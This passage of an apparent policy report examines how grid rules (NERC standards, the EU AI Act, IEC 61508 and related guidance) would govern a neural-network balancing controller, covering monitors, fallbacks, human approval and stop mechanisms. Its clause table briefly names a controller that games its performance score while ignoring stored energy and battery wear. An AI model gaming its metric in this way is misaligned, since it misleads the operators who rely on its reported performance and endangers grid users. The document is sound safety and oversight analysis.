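A company may have additional duties if a supplier hosts its controller. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) warns that cloud services and supplier-supported virtual platforms may expand a company's obligations to manage supply-chain risk. Those obligations would help establish who can change the controller, but not how it responds when a generator trips.

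### Control-room tools and data

NERC added rules on data quality and alarm monitors after the 2003 blackout. Another standard, BAL-005, covers the data used to calculate area control error (ACE). Balancing authorities must collect this data at least every six seconds, show operators when values are missing or invalid, and keep the system that calculates ACE available for at least 99.5% of the year.

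These rules would apply to the information a learned controller receives in a balancing area's control room. They would catch a dead meter or a stalled calculation, but a set of plausible wrong readings could go undetected. They also don't require a check on what the controller does with good data, so its software could be available for 100% of the year and still send harmful commands for part of it.

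A separate monitor could fill part of this gap by comparing each command with the grid's response and counting how often the safety filter intervenes.

### Operators' training and authority

NERC's petition for the standard PER-006-1 asked FERC to require training on protection systems and remedial action schemes for the staff who need it. Automatic generation control is not a remedial action scheme, so replacing it with a neural network would not trigger this requirement. NERC also requires certified operators in control rooms, but it certifies only people, so software that took over part of an operator's job would not need a similar certification.

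The rules on authority also assume that a person is in charge. NERC defines an operating instruction as a command from operating personnel. Generator operators must normally obey one, but a set-point that software sends on its own doesn't meet the definition. A battery owner who received a strange command from an AI controller could therefore refuse it without breaching that duty. Being able to refuse is a useful safeguard when a person has time to notice the command, but a fleet that follows commands automatically would already have responded.

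Operators would need practice running the grid without the controller, but they would get little if the controller were reliable. Simulator exercises could provide that practice by having the controller fail in different ways, including the awkward case where it keeps running but gives bad commands.

### What NERC has said about AI

NERC said in a November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations that human operators should have the final say. The paper is guidance, so a company would not violate a standard merely by ignoring it and giving a learned controller full authority.

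A few months earlier, NERC had told the US Department of Energy in *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* that AI could improve load frequency control, which is the job of a balancing controller. It also suggested using AI to adapt protection settings automatically. The comments focused on benefits, and NERC described its view as preliminary. In a footnote, it disclosed that AI had generated some of the information it reviewed to compile its list of uses. The list is therefore better evidence that NERC is open to the idea than that the technology works.

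More recent activity has mostly concerned AI as a user of electricity, as with the new standards for data centres. ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (February 2026) lists nine standards due to take effect between April 2026 and October 2028. They cover topics including extreme temperatures, inverter ride-through and network security monitoring, and none of their titles refers to AI. The letter also announces a NERC roadmap for the CIP standards, but mentions AI only as a source of demand.

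### Human approval

Giving operators the final say works best when they have minutes to decide. In the 1,100 MW import example, the two remaining lines can each carry 550 MW for five minutes after a trip, and the batteries respond within one minute. That leaves up to four minutes for an operator to approve the response. The operator may also know something that isn't in the controller's data, such as that a crew is working near one of the lines.

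At the speed of AGC, nobody can approve each command. A controller that sends commands every four seconds sends 7,200 in an eight-hour shift.

Approval can fail at slower speeds too. A dispatch that changes every five minutes gives an operator 96 proposals per eight-hour shift. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, the operator will see one about every ten shifts, and anyone would find it hard to stay suspicious for that long. NERC suggested in its comments that AI could let less experienced operators do the work of senior ones, but less experienced operators are also the least likely to recognise a bad proposal.

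People can keep the final say by approving what the controller may do. They can set its power cap, approve each software version, tighten a limit when a storm is coming, and decide when it may return to service after the fallback has taken over. Dy Liacco gave operators much the same role in 1967. Operators would still review individual actions that take effect slowly, but not faster ones.

### The EU AI Act

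The EU AI Act is the only law discussed here that regulates AI by name. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply. The supplier must then manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its training data, keep logs and technical documentation, and design it for human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

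It is unclear whether a balancing controller would qualify as a safety component. The act's definition includes components whose failure endangers people or property, which could describe a controller able to cause a blackout. But the act's preamble describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect it directly and "are not necessary in order for the system to function". Since a grid can't function without balancing, the preamble's description could make an AI-based safety filter high-risk but not the learned controller behind it, even though the controller has far more influence over the grid.

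If the controller qualifies, its supplier can generally assess compliance itself, whereas PRC-012 requires someone other than the owner to approve a remedial action scheme.

The act handles retraining better. A significant change normally requires a new assessment, but if the supplier described planned changes in the original assessment, a controller that keeps learning can make those changes without a new one. A description such as "The model will be updated regularly" would permit almost any change, so the description for a grid controller would have to specify which commands may change and by how much.

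Under the act's human oversight rules, people must be able to interrupt a high-risk system and halt it in a safe state. For a battery fleet, the stop button should hand control to the fallback at the fleet's present output, because a safe state doesn't mean zero output.

The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for this group of high-risk systems, so suppliers should check the current legal text. Under a transitional rule, the act covers most systems already in service on the start date only if their design later changes significantly. This gives operators some reason to install a controller early, but the rule leaves open whether retraining the controller would count as such a change.

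### Functional safety

Functional safety is the discipline of ensuring that automatic protection works when needed. Its main general standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508, sets four safety integrity levels. For a function that works continuously, the lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours (about 11 years).

Showing this with 95% confidence from operating experience alone would take about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure. Fifty sites could accumulate those hours in about eight months, but their hours could be added together only if the sites failed independently, and sites running the same software may not.

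Engineers normally fill this gap with evidence about how they designed the software. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, explains why that is difficult for AI. Safety arguments have traditionally relied on showing that a system is deterministic (the same inputs always produce the same response) and that everything it does is safe. A neural network with fixed weights can be deterministic, but it is much harder to show that everything it does is safe, because its behaviour comes from data rather than written requirements.

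IET concludes that AI will need alternative safety arguments and organises them around ten subjects, including hazards, data, testing, human factors and maintenance. It recommends applying configuration control to data and AI algorithm development as well as to software and hardware, which would close much of the gap in CIP-010. It also considers using a system only in conditions for which it has been validated to be critical. The guidance is meant to supplement IEC 61508, and IET warns that following the guidance alone may not be enough to comply with the law.

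TR 5469, the 2024 ISO and IEC technical report on functional safety and AI, is also guidance. It distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that engineers have separated from the safety function so that it can't interfere. The second arrangement is much easier to justify. Engineers could apply IEC 61508 to the battery fleet's power cap, monitor and fallback controller, and treat the neural network as something those devices must restrain.

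The separation is only partial if the operator counts on the learned controller for reserve. If the controller has to deliver the batteries' 300 MW within 6.4 seconds of a large loss, it is performing a safety function. The fallback could do this instead by responding to frequency at each battery, with the learned controller handling only the slower adjustments.

### Clauses that could fill the gaps

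In the table below, "adapted" marks a clause that applies an existing rule or published recommendation to a new case. "Inferred" marks a clause that follows from the failures and calculations discussed so far but has no direct source among these rules.

| Failure | Nearest rule | Gap | Possible new clause | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller swings to full power by mistake | PRC-012 test of inadvertent operation | AGC is exempt, and the test has no frequency limit | Apply the test to any controller with a large enough worst-case swing, and add a frequency limit | Adapted from NERC; frequency limit inferred |
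| Retraining changes the controller's behaviour | CIP-010 | New weights may not register, and the checks concern cyber security | Record every change to weights, prompts and data sources, and compare old and new commands before use | Record adapted from Ampyx Cyber; comparison inferred |
| Conditions differ from training | PRC-012 five-yearly evaluation | Conditions can change within hours | Hand over to the fallback outside the tested range of inertia and network layouts | Adapted from IET |
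| Controllers destabilise one another | PRC-012 check for adverse interactions | Applies only to remedial action schemes | Simulate all large controllers together before approving or changing one | Adapted from NERC |
| Many sites share one fault | TPL-001 category P5 | Covers protection at one location | Limit the megawatts that may run the same software version | Inferred |
| Data is wrong but plausible | Rules on data quality | Quality flags may show nothing unusual | Test with measurement errors chosen to do harm, and give the fallback its own meters | Inferred |
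| Controller games its score | BAL-001 | CPS1 ignores stored energy and battery wear | Monitor both, and set a minimum for stored energy | Inferred |
| Operators can't take over | PER-006-1 | Training covers protection and remedial action schemes | Hold regular simulator exercises in which the controller fails | Adapted from NERC |

Grid companies could reasonably object that more process would slow useful automation. If a new version of the controller saved $500 an hour, a four-month review would cost about $1.5 million in lost savings. Delay can also be unsafe, because the old version stays in service with any faults the new one would have fixed. NERC's drafting team took this kind of burden seriously when it kept ordinary controls out of the RAS definition.

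The objection is strongest against repeating the full review after every retraining. It would be better to review the cap, filter, fallback and test procedure once, then let new versions enter service when they pass the tests. A change to any of the reviewed parts would require another full review. Approving a weekly retraining might then take hours instead of months, but safety would depend on the tests and the cap being good enough to contain a bad version.

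Small controllers could also have lighter requirements, as limited-impact schemes do under PRC-012. The threshold should then count all the megawatts that the same software controls, so that a supplier couldn't avoid it by dividing a large fleet into small sites.
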